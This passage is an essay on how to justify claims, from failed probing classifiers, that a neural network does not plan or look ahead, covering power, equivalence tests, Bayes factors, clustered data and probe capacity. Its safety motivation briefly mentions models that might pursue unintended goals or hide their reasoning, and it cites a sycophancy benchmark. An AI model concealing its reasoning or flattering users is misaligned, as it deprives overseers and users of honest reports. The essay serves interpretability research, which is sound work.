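# What it takes to show by probing that a neural network does not look ahead

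## What a negative probing result claims

Probing is a method for studying what a neural network represents internally. A network processes its input through a stack of layers, each of which produces long lists of numbers called activations. A language model has one list for every token (a word or piece of a word) at each layer, and a network that plays chess may have one for every square. Researchers run the network on many inputs without training it further, record the activations at some layer and position, and train a small separate model, the probe, to predict a chosen fact from them. If the probe predicts well on inputs it wasn't trained on, the activations contain that fact in a form the probe can use.

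A probe may be trained to predict a future fact from a network's current activations, such as the move a chess network will make two turns later. If the probe succeeds, the network appears to represent that move in advance. Some researchers conclude from a failed probe that the network does not plan, but that conclusion needs much more evidence than the failure alone.

### A probe on a chess network

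*Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (Razlighi, Mahdavi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) trains an image-generating model to solve chess puzzles. The model receives a picture of the board and marks its move on it, with blue for the square the piece leaves and red for the square where it lands. Its training examples show no moves after this one. The paper then checks whether the model's activations also hold the opponent's reply and the model's own follow-up move.

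Their probe is linear. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the general form of a linear probe as ŷ = g(Wh + b), where h is the list of activations, W and b are the weights that the probe learns, and g turns the result into a prediction. Here h has 4,096 numbers for each square, and the output is the probability that the square belongs to the follow-up move. The probe was trained on 20,000 puzzles and tested on 3,679 others. It ranked the squares in each puzzle and was scored by average precision, which reaches 100% when the right squares rank above all the others. The researchers left out every square that the earlier moves use, because otherwise the probe could have succeeded just by detecting the painted mark.

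A probe on the trained model's activations scored 47.1% on the follow-up, where a random ranking scores 2.5%. The same kind of probe scored 41.4% without the network, using only a plain description of the board and the correct first move, so the activations add 5.7 points. A null result is a score that does not clearly exceed its baseline, so a score of 41% from the activations would have been a null result even though it is about sixteen times chance.

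In this experiment, the future-state variable (the fact about the future that the probe has to predict) is the follow-up move. Its horizon, the number of steps ahead it lies, is two, as it is for the probe on the chess network Leela in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). Razlighi and colleagues took the follow-up from the puzzle's recorded solution, so on a puzzle where the model would later go wrong, their probe is marked wrong unless it predicts a move that the model would not have made.

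A network looks ahead when it uses represented future states, moves or words to choose its present output, and even the 5.7 points do not show that. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes "planning-compatible representations", which probing can reveal, from "causally active planning sites", which researchers can establish only by intervening, replacing activations and checking whether the output changes.

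### Why people want the negative claim

A network can't look ahead without representing information about the future, so proof that it has no such representation would rule out lookahead. That is a strong conclusion to draw from a simple classifier. A successful probe leaves the question open, because the network may not use the representation that the probe finds.

Computer scientists have long distinguished agents that deliberate from agents that react. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) says that a deliberative agent keeps an internal representation of its environment and reasons over it, while a reactive agent applies condition-action rules and responds at once. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes planning as reasoning about which sequence of actions will succeed best. The difference matters for safety because, according to *Detecting and Characterizing Planning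 in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025), hidden planning could enable a model to pursue unintended goals or conceal its reasoning. Evidence that a system reacts to its input without internal planning would remove part of that worry.

The probe found later moves in the chess model's activations, even though the model runs no search, compares no alternatives, and commits to each move before it generates the next. Outwardly the model looks reactive, so one could easily conclude too early that it does not look ahead.

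### Four explanations of a failed probe

Barez and colleagues mention that probe accuracy may be low because the information is absent or because the probe is not expressive enough to extract it. There are at least two other possible explanations. The network may represent the variable at a layer, at a position or on inputs that nobody examined, or the experiment may have been too small to detect an existing signal.

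Sion (2026) encountered nearly all of these difficulties in *Before the Choice*, which tested a single language model, Gemma-4-31B. The model read small route-finding problems in text and answered each with one letter, choosing between two opening actions, A and B, that each led through named states to a reward. A probe used the activations just before that answer to identify, from six names, the second state on the branch the model rejected. It had to be right on both problems in a matched pair, which blind guessing achieves about 2.8% of the time. The probe succeeded on 2.0% of 293 pairs, while a baseline that saw only seven features of the text and the model's answer succeeded on 19.5%.

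The probe missed the pass mark that Sion had set in advance. He then tried the same probe design on a much easier task, finding the names of states that appeared in the prompt, including states on the chosen branch, and it could not do that reliably either. The design compared activations with a fixed, context-free vector for each name, and those vectors gave the probe too little information. The first result is therefore almost no evidence about whether Gemma represents the rejected branch.

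A less obvious mismatch of form appears in research on Othello, a board game in which players flip each other's discs. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) reports that linear probes did poorly at reading the board from a network trained on sequences of moves, and that probes with a hidden layer did much better. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) then showed that linear probes work once the labels change from black and white to "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured both versions on the original network. A linear probe reached an accuracy of 0.986 with mine, theirs and empty as labels, but 0.745 with black, white and empty, which is below the 0.80 of a baseline that uses who placed a disc on each square, and when, but does not compute the flips.

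Labelling discs as black or white describes the same board as labelling them by whether they belong to the player to move. But a disc is black either when it belongs to the player to move and that player is Black, or when neither is true, and a linear probe cannot compute this from separate signals for whose disc it is and whose turn it is. Someone who tried only the black-and-white labels would have reported a null result for a network that predicts a legal move 99.94% of the time. This example concerns the current board, but a probe for a disc's colour three moves from now could fail in the same way.

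Sion's later experiments show that a probe's accuracy depends on the layer it reads and the size of its training set. He rebuilt both the task and the probe, then first tested whether the probe could identify the first state on the chosen branch from twelve candidates. It did so in 39.9% of cases at layer 56 and 75.2% at layer 40. The amount of training data mattered about as much. Accuracy rose from 39.4% to 75.2% as the training set grew from roughly 218 problems to 852, and reached 88.6% with a larger set.

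Using a probe that had passed its checks, he returned to the rejected branch and tried to read which of two continuations there led to the reward. The probe was right 52.1% of the time when the decisive rules came late in the prompt, against 50% for guessing, and 70.3% of the time when they came early. The two sets of problems differ in other ways, so the comparison is not matched, but an experimenter who had used only late-rule prompts would have gotten a null result.

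The 95% interval for those prompts runs from 48.0% to 55.7%, so the null result could reflect either no signal or a modest one that the experiment was too small to detect. Sion estimated that a new test on about 600 groups of problems would have a power of only about 35%, meaning a 35% chance of detecting a true advantage of two points, and he decided not to run it.

### Why "no information about the future" is usually the wrong claim

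The activations of most networks contain information about the future for a reason unrelated to planning, so it is usually false to report a null probing result as showing that they contain none. Suppose a chess program is a giant table that lists one move for each board, and it plays against another such table. The program does not look ahead. But anyone who has both tables and the present board, x, can work out the program's move two turns later, y, by looking up its move, then the reply, then its next move. So y is a function of x, and the present board contains complete information about y.

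Activations can inherit this information. A deterministic network computes h = f(x), and Garg repeats a standard result from information theory that no representation holds more information about a target than its input does. That is, I(h; y) ≤ I(x; y), where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The two sides are equal whenever x can be recovered from h. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that transformer language models meet this condition, because different input texts produce different activations. They ran billions of tests on six models without finding two texts that produced the same activations, and they wrote an algorithm that reconstructs the exact text from the activations. The condition holds even before training, so a language model with random weights already "contains"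 every future fact that its prompt determines.

Randomness weakens the argument slightly. When an opponent is unpredictable or a model samples its words at random, the input determines only the probability of each possible future, though those probabilities are still information about the future.

Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task from a lossless encoding. The open question is whether the network's own processing has made the variable easier for a modest probe to read than it was in the raw input. A network that looks ahead should have done some of this processing, unlike a lookup table, which does none.

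### What a defensible claim names

A negative claim that can survive all this names its future-state variable, its probe family (the set of functions that the probe may learn, such as all linear maps), a set of sites S, meaning layers and positions, and an effect size δ. It then says that

max A(s) − B < δ, over all sites s in S,

where A(s) is the best test score that a probe from the family reaches at site s, and B is the score of the best baseline. Both scores refer to a stated population of inputs.

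If the chess probe had only matched its baseline, the claim would have been roughly that, on puzzles of this sort, a logistic-regression probe trained on 20,000 puzzles, at the four layers and three stages of image generation examined, does not beat the board-and-first-move baseline on the follow-up by more than about one point. The test set could have supported a margin of about one point, since the actual gain of 5.7 points had a 95% interval from 4.7 to 6.7. This narrow claim would not rule out other forms of lookahead, but another laboratory could test it and find it wrong.

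Barez and colleagues list "concluding that a property is not encoded based on low probe accuracy" as an inappropriate use of probing. This is sound advice about a bare accuracy figure, but it would go too far as a general ban, because then no probing experiment could ever count against lookahead. Sion insists that failed detection does not automatically show absence, but also holds that a null result from a sensitive and well-powered test must be able to constrain a specific hypothesis.

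The usual standards for probing are not enough for that, since they mostly guard against false positives. Barez and colleagues, for instance, recommend minimally expressive probes unless something justifies more complexity, and a weak probe makes a false negative more likely. A negative claim needs these seven things:

1. **A named variable and probe family**, so that readers know what failed to predict what.
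2. **Enough training data** for the probe to learn the variable if the activations offer it.
3. **Enough independent test data**, counted in separate games or texts, because positions from one game resemble each other.
4. **An adequate search** over layers, positions, horizons and inputs.
5. **Baselines**, such as the same probe on the raw input or on an untrained network.
6. **A positive control**, a case that certainly contains the signal and on which the same procedure finds it.
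7. **A reported upper bound on the effect**, from a confidence interval or from an equivalence test, which can show an effect to be smaller than a margin fixed in advance.

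## How much a non-significant probe score can rule out

Suppose a probe has to predict which of two moves a game-playing network will make three turns from now. Each move is the right answer half the time, so guessing scores 50%, and the probe gets 53% of 200 test positions right. This score is non-significant on a standard test because luck alone could easily have produced it, but a real, modest signal could have produced it just as easily. The largest signal that the score can't rule out depends mostly on the number of test positions, and an experimenter can calculate it in advance.

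### False positives, false negatives and power

A false positive is a significant score from a probe that has no real advantage over its baseline. A false negative is a non-significant score from a probe that does have one. Experimenters choose the false positive rate, α, usually 5%. The false negative rate depends on the size of the advantage and the amount of test data. Power is one minus the false negative rate, so a test with 80% power misses the advantage one time in five. Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2024) point out in *Replication of null results* that a null result is more ambiguous when power is lower.

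A test's power depends on the size of the effect, so a claim of "90% power" means little unless the effect size is given. With 200 positions, a test at the 5% significance level has about a 14% chance of detecting a probe whose true accuracy is 52%, a 41% chance at 55%, and a nearly 90% chance at 60%.

Language researchers have often skipped this calculation. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) reviewed existing papers and datasets in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* and concluded that underpowered experiments were common. A typical machine-translation test set of 2,000 sentences had only about 75% power to detect a difference of one point in BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality.

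### The minimum detectable effect

The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that a test would detect with a given power, here 80%. Calculating it requires the standard error, which measures how much a score varies by chance from one test set to another. For N independent items that are each right or wrong, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error as √(s(1−s)/N), where s is the score. For scores near 50%, this is about 0.5/√N, or 3.5 percentage points for 200 items.

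A one-sided 5% test calls a score significant if it lies more than 1.645 standard errors above 50%. With 200 items, the threshold is 55.8%. A probe whose true accuracy is exactly 55.8% will land above the threshold only half the time, so its power is 50%. To land above it 80% of the time, the probe needs a true accuracy another 0.842 standard errors higher. Adding the two distances gives

minimum detectable effect = (1.645 + 0.842) × 0.5/√N ≈ 2.49 × 0.5/√N.

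That is 8.8 points for 200 items and 5.6 points for 500. Halving the effect takes four times as many items.

The one-sided test suits probing because only scores above the baseline count as evidence of lookahead. Miller uses a two-sided test, which replaces 2.49 with 2.80 and raises the figure for 200 items to 9.9 points. The 0.5 depends on the baseline, and is closer to 0.3 when guessing would score 10%.

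The same arithmetic applies to Sion's published result for the rejected branch on late-rule prompts. Its 95% interval was nearly 8 points wide, which implies a standard error of about 2 points and a minimum detectable effect of about 5. The experiment would probably have detected a true probe accuracy of 56%, but it had little chance of detecting one of 52%.

### Equivalence tests

The minimum detectable effect depends on the experiment's design, so it is the same whether the probe later scores 50% or 55%. Determining what a particular score rules out requires an equivalence test. Its null hypothesis is that the probe's advantage is at least some margin, say 2 points, rather than the usual null hypothesis of no advantage. The test rejects this hypothesis if the score plus 1.645 standard errors is below 52%.

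If the probe has no real advantage, its score will still land above 50% about half the time. A test set just large enough to exclude 2 points from a score of exactly 50% would therefore succeed only half the time. That test set has about 1,700 items. Succeeding 80% of the time takes the same extra 0.842 standard errors as before:

N = (2.49 × 0.5/0.02)² ≈ 3,900.

| Independent test items | Minimum detectable effect, and margin excluded 80% of the time if there is no signal | Upper bound if the probe scores exactly 50% |
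|---|---|---|
| 200 | 8.8 points | 5.8 points |
| 500 | 5.6 points | 3.7 points |
| 1,000 | 3.9 points | 2.6 points |
| 3,900 | 2.0 points | 1.3 points |
| 10,000 | 1.2 points | 0.8 points |

The usual equivalence test is two-sided. It combines two one-sided tests (TOST) to check whether the effect lies between −Δ and +Δ, where Δ is the margin. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, plans TOST sample sizes with the same constants, 1.645 and 0.842, and describes the result as 80% power, but that is the power of each one-sided test. By the exact formula in *Efficient model-based Bioequivalence Testing* (2020), both tests succeed together only about 60% of the time with 3,900 items, and reaching 80% takes about 5,350. For a probe, the one-sided version is usually enough. *Effects of tDCS on the attentional blink revisited*, a replication attempt in brain-stimulation research,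 also uses the one-sided version because only one direction of effect was of interest.

The calculations so far compare the probe with a fixed 50%. When the comparison is with a baseline probe on the same items, the calculation uses how often exactly one of the two probes is right. Singh calls this rate the discordance and uses its square root in place of the 0.5. With a discordance of 10%, about 1,550 items are enough for a 2-point margin. Treating the two scores as if they came from separate test sets would raise the requirement to about 7,700, so the item-by-item results are worth keeping.

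Choosing the margin is harder than running the test. A margin chosen after seeing the data can always be made wide enough for the test to pass. To address this, *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports the smallest margin that each of its null results would pass and treats it only as an exclusion bound, meaning that the data rule out effects at least that large. For one replication with 33 items, the bound was 0.427 standard deviations, which is too wide to be useful, and the paper calls the result inconclusive.

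The brain-stimulation replication set its margin at the effect size that the earlier study had only a 33% chance of detecting. A probing experiment could set its margin the same way. If a published claim of lookahead rests on 500 independent test items, the margin is about 2.7 points. A new experiment that rules out an effect that large would show that the original experiment had less than a 33% chance of detecting any signal that remains, though it would not show that the signal is absent.

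A tight bound can also mislead if the score could not have varied much. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) asked eight language models whether someone had just altered their internal computation. The score was AUROC, the probability that a model's answer ranks an altered run above an unaltered one, with ties counting as half. The AUROC was 50.07% over 11,216 pairs, and an equivalence test put the advantage over chance below 0.15 points.

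If each pair had been like a coin flip, that many pairs could not have given a bound much below 0.8 points. The bound was probably lower because the models' answers hardly varied, so most pairs were ties. In one model the yes-or-no answer never changed, yet the confidence attached to it separated altered from unaltered runs with an AUROC of 64.7%. The bound is valid for the yes-or-no answer but does not cover the confidence. Similarly, a probe that always predicts one class will score exactly 50% on a balanced test set of any size, so experimenters should check the probe's graded outputs as well as its accuracy.

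### Bayes factors

A Bayes factor compares how probable the data are under two hypotheses. The version for null results, BF₀₁, is the probability of the data if there is no effect, divided by their probability if there is one. A value of 10 means the data are ten times as probable without an effect. By convention, 3 counts as substantial evidence for no effect and 10 as strong evidence.

To calculate it, one has to say beforehand which effects would be plausible if there were a signal. Suppose these follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of τ, and the probe's score has standard error σ. If the probe scores exactly 50%, then

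BF₀₁ = √(1 + τ²/σ²).

With τ at 5 points, 500 items give a Bayes factor of 2.4 and 4,000 items give 6.4, so even a score of exactly 50% on 500 items is only weak evidence against a signal of this kind. Doubling τ to 10 points raises the Bayes factor for 500 items to 4.6 without any new data, because a hypothesis that allows for large effects fits a score of 50% less well. The choice of τ therefore matters as much as the choice of margin in an equivalence test.

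The two methods can disagree because an equivalence test checks whether the effect is small, while a Bayes factor of this kind measures the evidence that it is exactly zero. With enough data, a probe that truly beats its baseline by 0.3 points will pass a 2-point equivalence test and still produce a Bayes factor that favours an effect. For claims about lookahead, the equivalence test seems the better default, because activations often carry a little information about the future for reasons unrelated to planning.

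### How often null results turn out to be inconclusive

Pawel and colleagues reanalysed null results from the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, a large effort to repeat published experiments. The project had counted a null result as replicated if the original experiment and the repeat were both non-significant, and by that rule 11 of 15 succeeded. The rule is flawed because anyone can satisfy it by making the repeat too small to detect an effect.

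Pawel and colleagues applied an equivalence test with a generous margin of 0.74 standard deviations and required both experiments to pass. Only 4 of the 15 pairs did. When they required a Bayes factor above 3 from both experiments, only one pair passed. Getting back to 11 successes would have required a margin of more than 2 standard deviations, which would count very large effects as absent.

Other fields have produced more informative null results. Hoekstra, Monden and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian reanalysis of null results reported in medicine*, examined 43 null results from the 2015 volume of the *New England Journal of Medicine* and found that, on average, they gave strong evidence that the treatment had no effect. The strength of the evidence varied a lot, and sample size predicted it better than the p-value did. A null result can therefore be useful evidence, but a reader has to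 know how large the experiment was to judge it.

Developers compress language models to make them cheaper to run, and often announce that the compressed model performs as well as the original. Singh audited 16 such claims and found none that had declared a numerical margin in advance. By contrast, *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), which examines a benchmark for sycophancy (a model's tendency to give way to its user), ran equivalence tests on its own null results and accepted only one. That result, based on 196 items, passed at a margin of 4.5 points, with a Bayes factor of 11.89. Another comparison used fewer items, could exclude only effects larger than 15.2 points, and is reported as unresolved.

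### Tokens and moves are not independent

So far, N has meant the number of independent items, but the items in probing datasets are seldom independent. One text supplies hundreds of tokens, and one chess game supplies dozens of positions. If a probe wrongly predicts where a game is heading at move 20, it will probably be wrong at move 21 too, so the second error adds little information.

The usual correction uses the intracluster correlation, ρ. It measures how alike two items from the same group are, and here it applies to whether the probe gets them right. With m items in each group, the variance of the score grows by a factor called the design effect:

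design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

The effective sample size is the number of items divided by the design effect. For 200 texts of 105 tokens each, with an intraclass correlation of ρ = 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 104 × 0.05 = 6.2, so the 21,000 tokens provide as much information as about 3,400 independent ones. This raises the minimum detectable effect from 0.9 points to 2.1. An experimenter who ignored the grouping would therefore claim to rule out effects that are too small for the data to exclude.

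Longer texts would hardly help, because the effective sample size stays below 200/0.05 = 4,000 however long they are. Spreading the same 21,000 tokens over 1,000 texts of 21 tokens would raise it to 10,500. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* likewise advises that in trials that assign whole classrooms to a teaching method, the number of groups usually matters more than the number of people in each.

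A ρ of 0.05 may well be too low. Miller compared standard errors with and without the correction on three sets of test questions. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the corrected standard error was 3.05 times the uncorrected one. Solving the formula for ρ with his three ratios gives values between about 0.09 and 0.54. These values come from language models answering questions, so they don't carry over directly to probes. But if ρ were 0.28, the middle value, the 21,000 tokens would be equivalent to only about 700 independent ones, and the minimum detectable effect would be 4.7 points.

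The design effect also assumes that any two tokens in a text are equally alike, whereas neighbouring tokens usually resemble each other more than distant ones do. Resampling whole episodes avoids that assumption. An episode is the unit that the experimenter drew independently, such as a text or a game. The procedure, known as a cluster bootstrap, works like this for 200 texts:

1. Draw 200 texts at random from the test set, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
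2. Keep every token of each text drawn, and calculate the probe's score minus the baseline's score on them.
3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Take the value that 95% of the differences fall below as the upper bound on the advantage.

The probe and its baseline are scored on the same texts in every bootstrap draw, so the procedure also keeps the benefit of pairing. The training and test sets must not share episodes either, or the probe can succeed by recognising a game it has already seen. If fifty games share their first fifteen moves, the opening may be a better unit than the game. With only a dozen or so episodes, the bootstrap becomes unreliable, and the only real solution is to collect more.

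These statistical methods are not new. *evalci* (2026), a software library that applies such corrections to tests of language models, describes all its routines as decades old. The resulting bound applies only to the probe as trained, since more training data might have produced a better probe. A search over many layers also needs a correction for the number of tests.

### How far a null result should shift belief

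Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that a network looks ahead and that it doesn't, and then a probe returns a null result. Bayes' rule says to multiply the odds of lookahead by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a null result if the network looks ahead, divided by its probability if the network doesn't:

likelihood ratio = (1 − power)/(1 − α).

With 80% power and α at 5%, a non-significant score is 0.20/0.95 = 0.21 times as likely if the network looks ahead as if it doesn't, so it lowers a 50% belief in lookahead to 17%. This calculation assumes that any network that looks ahead carries a signal this particular probe can read.

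That is false if the experimenter chose the wrong variable, site or probe family. A network might plan in terms of a goal square, for example, while the experimenter probes for a move. Suppose the chance of having chosen the right variable is 0.6, the chance of having then examined the right site is 0.8, and the chance that the probe family can read the variable there is 0.7. These numbers are only illustrations. With a statistical power of 0.9, the overall sensitivity is

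0.6 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.30.

Putting 0.30 in place of the power gives a likelihood ratio of 0.70/0.95 = 0.73, and the 50% belief falls only to about 42%. (A probe aimed at the wrong variable will still produce a false positive now and then. Counting those brings the figure to 41%.)

More test data would barely help, since raising the statistical power from 0.9 to 1 lowers the belief that the network looks ahead by only about a percentage point. Repeating the experiment on new texts does little more, because a probe for the wrong variable fails every time. Under these assumptions, no number of repetitions can bring the belief below about 40%. Raising the chances of having the right variable, site and probe family to 0.9 each would bring it to about 26% after a single null result, so once the statistical power is decent, effort is better spent on those three choices.

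The calculation also treats every non-significant score alike. With the 200 test positions, we can compare the hypothesis that the probe has no advantage with the hypothesis that it has an advantage of 8.8 points. A score of 50% favours no advantage by about 22 to 1. A score of 55.5%, just below the threshold for significance, favours the 8.8-point advantage by about 2 to 1. Readers can't distinguish these two results if a report describes both only as "not significant".

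### The case for saying only "not established"

Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, proposes a stricter rule for claims about what happens inside a network. A positive result counts only if it beats a control that lacks the specific information in question. A negative result supports only the conclusion "not established", because the network might use another part of its activations, a non-linear code, or untested components.

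The rule comes from Eftekharizadeh's study of how language models explain their answers. The prompt said that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option, and this cue made three models give that answer 64 to 68 percentage points more often. Eftekharizadeh then tested whether the model's later explanation drew on its representation of the cue. In one test, he or she erased the component of the activations that encoded which option the cue had named, and measured how much the prediction for the explanation's first word changed. On a scale where 1 is the effect of changing the cue itself, the estimate for Qwen3-1.7B was 0.0000, with a 95% interval from −0.0029 to 0.0030.

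That interval excludes any effect by that route larger than about 0.3% of the cue's natural effect. Under the rule, the verdict is "not established". An experiment on ten items with an interval from −0.5 to 0.5 would have received the same verdict, although it would have excluded almost nothing. In practice, the paper draws finer distinctions than its rule does. It reports that one model's test had a power of 0.860 against a target of 0.90 and calls that result correspondingly weaker. Its control interventions also pass a check only if their effects lie within ±0.10 of zero, which is in substance an equivalence test.

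Still, there is a good argument for the rule. Nobody has measured the 0.6, 0.8 and 0.7 in the calculation above, and the conclusion depends heavily on them. A sceptic who puts them at 0.3, 0.6 and 0.5 gets a belief of 48% after the null result, and an optimist who puts them all at 0.9 gets about 26%. Researchers who want to announce that a network doesn't plan could choose numbers that favour that conclusion, whereas reporting "not established" doesn't require choosing any.

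For a single probe at a few sites, the two approaches differ little in practice, since lowering the belief that the network looks ahead from 50% to 42% establishes almost nothing. They differ more when the search is thorough. If there were good grounds for putting the three chances at 0.95 each, with a power of 0.99, a null result would lower that belief from 50% to about 13%. Under the strict rule, researchers would describe this experiment in the same words as the weak one, so they would have no reason to do the harder work.

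*REACT to NHST* (Izbicki, Cabezas and colleagues, 2023) offers a rule that settles part of the dispute. Under this rule, one accepts the hypothesis of a negligible effect if the whole confidence interval lies within the margin, rejects it if the whole interval lies outside, and otherwise remains agnostic. Sion's late-rule result has a 90% interval from about 1 point below guessing to 5 points above, so one would remain agnostic with a margin of 2 points and accept the hypothesis with a margin of 6 points.

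This works well for the narrow claim that a given probe family, at given sites, beats its baseline by less than δ. The data bear directly on that claim, and calling it "not established" understates the evidence when the whole confidence interval lies within the margin. But the interval doesn't account for the chance that researchers probed for the wrong variable, so it can't settle whether the network looks ahead at all. The graded calculation is more informative on that question, provided that researchers publish the probabilities they assumed and show how the answer changes with them. A researcher could then accept the narrow claim at a margin of 2 points and still put the probability of lookahead at 40%.

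## Probe capacity and the amount of training data

Even a tight bound on a probe's test score does not show how well a more flexible probe, or the same probe trained on ten times as many examples, would do on the same activations.

### Usable information

The mutual information between activations and a variable includes everything the activations reveal about the variable, however hard it is to extract. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of encrypted messages. An opponent's intercepted messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, since someone with unlimited computation could decrypt them, but they are useless to anyone who can't.

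Their alternative, usable information, measures only what a given set of predictors can extract. For probing, that set is the probe family, V. Each probe f in V turns the activations h into a probability for every possible value of the variable y. Its loss on one example is −log f[h](y), which is small when the probe gave the true value a high probability. The best average loss in the family is

H_V(y | h) = min over f in V of E[−log f[h](y)].

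H_V(y) is the best average loss when the probes have to ignore h. The usable information is the improvement that h brings:

I_V(h → y) = H_V(y) − H_V(y | h).

If V contains every possible function, this equals the ordinary mutual information.

A simplified version of the Othello network shows how much mutual information and usable information can differ. Suppose the activations hold two independent numbers, a and b, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. For a given disc, a is +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move, and b is +1 if that player is Black. The disc is black exactly when ab = +1. The best logistic regression on a and b gives every disc a 50% chance of being black, so the usable information for that family of probes is 0 bits. A probe with a hidden layer can compute the product, so the usable information for its family is 1 bit, equal to the mutual information. *Bridging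 Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the general point that a highly non-linear encoding can have high mutual information with a variable but low usable information about it.

Processing can also increase usable information, although it can never increase mutual information. If the network's next layer computes ab, a linear probe on that layer can recover the full bit.

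A null result is therefore an estimate that I_V is close to zero for one particular probe family V, so a negative claim has to specify that family.

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Internal Planning in Language Models* that usable information depends on the units of y when y is a number and the probe's loss is squared error. Doubling the scale of y quadruples the usable information, but R², the share of variance that the probe explains, stays the same. Moves and words have no units, so this problem doesn't affect null results about them. For a numerical variable, such as the distance to a goal, R² is the safer figure to report.

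### Probes that merge different internal states

Mahran (2026) proves a broader limit in *What Lies Beyond Perception*. If a probe gives different outputs for two inputs, the network's internal states for those inputs must differ, but if it gives the same output, the states may still differ in a way that the probe ignores. Mahran concludes that a probe can establish that a network makes a distinction, but that only a probe that loses no information from the representation it reads can establish that the network does not make one.

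Every ordinary probe discards much of the information in the activations. For example, a linear probe with one output computes a weighted sum of perhaps 4,096 activations, which can change in 4,095 independent directions without changing the output.

The result is correct, and it means that a probe that merges states cannot prove absence unconditionally. But it settles less about lookahead than it seems to. Nobody needs a probe to find out whether a transformer language model merges two prompts, given the proof by Nikolaou and colleagues.

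A probe can also fail without merging different activations. Any two different lists of activations differ in at least one number, and some linear probe outputs that number, so the linear probes taken together merge no two lists. Yet none of them can compute the colour of the disc in the example above. A negative claim about lookahead has to concern what a probe family can compute from the activations, and usable information is the better measure of that.

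### Simple probes or the strongest probe

Many researchers prefer simple probes, because a complex probe might do the work itself and leave the experimenter to credit the network with it. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue for the opposite policy. For any probe q, let H_q(y | h) be its average loss. Then

H(y) − H_q(y | h) = I(h; y) − KL,

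where H(y) is the uncertainty about y before anyone looks at the activations, and KL measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the correct ones. KL is never negative, so every probe underestimates the mutual information, and the best-performing probe underestimates it least. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that experimenters should use the best probe they can train, however complex it is.

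The equation also helps interpret failures. The KL term combines the effects of a probe family that is too weak, a training set that is too small and an optimiser that stopped at a poor solution, all of which push the score towards a null result.

Pimentel and colleagues then conclude that a perfect probe for grammar would reveal facts about language but nothing about the network, because a language model's activations preserve the information in its input. The same problem arises when probing for future moves. A probe containing a chess engine could read the current board from the activations and run its own search. It could predict the follow-up move very well even if the network never looked beyond the present move, so its success would show only that the activations contain the board.

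The two sides have since moved closer together. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend the distinction between a representation that is rich in knowledge and a probe that has learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues had called this distinction a false dichotomy. *Pareto Probing* (2020) treats a probe's accuracy and complexity as separate goals and trades them off. Pimentel and colleagues themselves recommend that future work define and measure how easily a probe can extract the information.

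The dispute over how simple a probe should be is mostly about probes that succeed. Simplicity guards against crediting the network with something the probe computed itself, and that risk doesn't arise when the probe fails. If a linear probe fails, the network may still encode the future non-linearly, whereas the failure of a larger, properly trained probe rules out more possibilities. Someone who wants to show that a network does not look ahead should therefore use the strongest probe that the training data can support, provided it could not work out the future from the input by itself. A probe that could do so would succeed on almost any network, so its success would not be evidence that this one looks ahead.

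Reporting results for several probe families, from linear maps to networks with a few hidden layers, is better still, because it shows readers which probes the claim holds for. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a survey, mentions studies in which complex probes scored higher than simple ones but showed similar relative trends. That is reassuring when comparing two layers or two networks, but it doesn't help with a null result, which depends on the absolute score.

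### Two cases in which the readout mattered

The history of the Othello network supports using more than one family of probe. The linear probes failed because of the black-and-white labels, but their failure had suggested that the network stored the board non-linearly. Probes with a hidden layer found the board with the same labels. A hidden layer can compensate for a poor choice of label that nobody has noticed, so there is good reason to include one before claiming that something is absent.

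A more recent paper, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), tested the language model GPT-OSS-20B on navigation. The prompt contained a text grid showing walls, open squares, a goal and the agent's position, and asked for the next step. The researchers took activations from the end of the prompt, before the model began its written reasoning. They trained a probe to predict what a square contained from these activations and the square's coordinates. Applying the probe to every square gives a decoded map of the grid.

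A probe with a hidden layer of 1,024 units had an accuracy of about 70% overall and 75.7% on 11-by-11 grids. A linear probe reached 39.1% on the same grids. The researchers think the gap suggests that the model encodes its environment non-linearly.

The design of the probe offers a simpler explanation. A linear probe that receives the activations h and the coordinates (x, y) gives each kind of content c the score

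u_c·h + v_c x + w_c y + b_c.

Within one grid, h is the same for every square, so the first term adds the same amount to every square's score for "goal". The differences in score between squares are therefore the same in every grid. If the score is higher at (3, 4) than at (8, 2) in one grid, it is higher there in all of them, wherever the goal is. This probe would fail to locate a moving goal even if the activations held the goal's coordinates as plain numbers, because finding the goal requires comparing h with x and y, and a weighted sum can't do that.

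A separate linear probe for each square would avoid the problem. Without that test, the 39.1% is weak evidence about whether the model's map is linear. An experimenter who had trained only this linear probe could easily have concluded that the model has hardly any map.

### How a shortage of training examples hides a signal

Even the right probe family fails if the training set is too small. A simple classifier makes it possible to calculate by how much.

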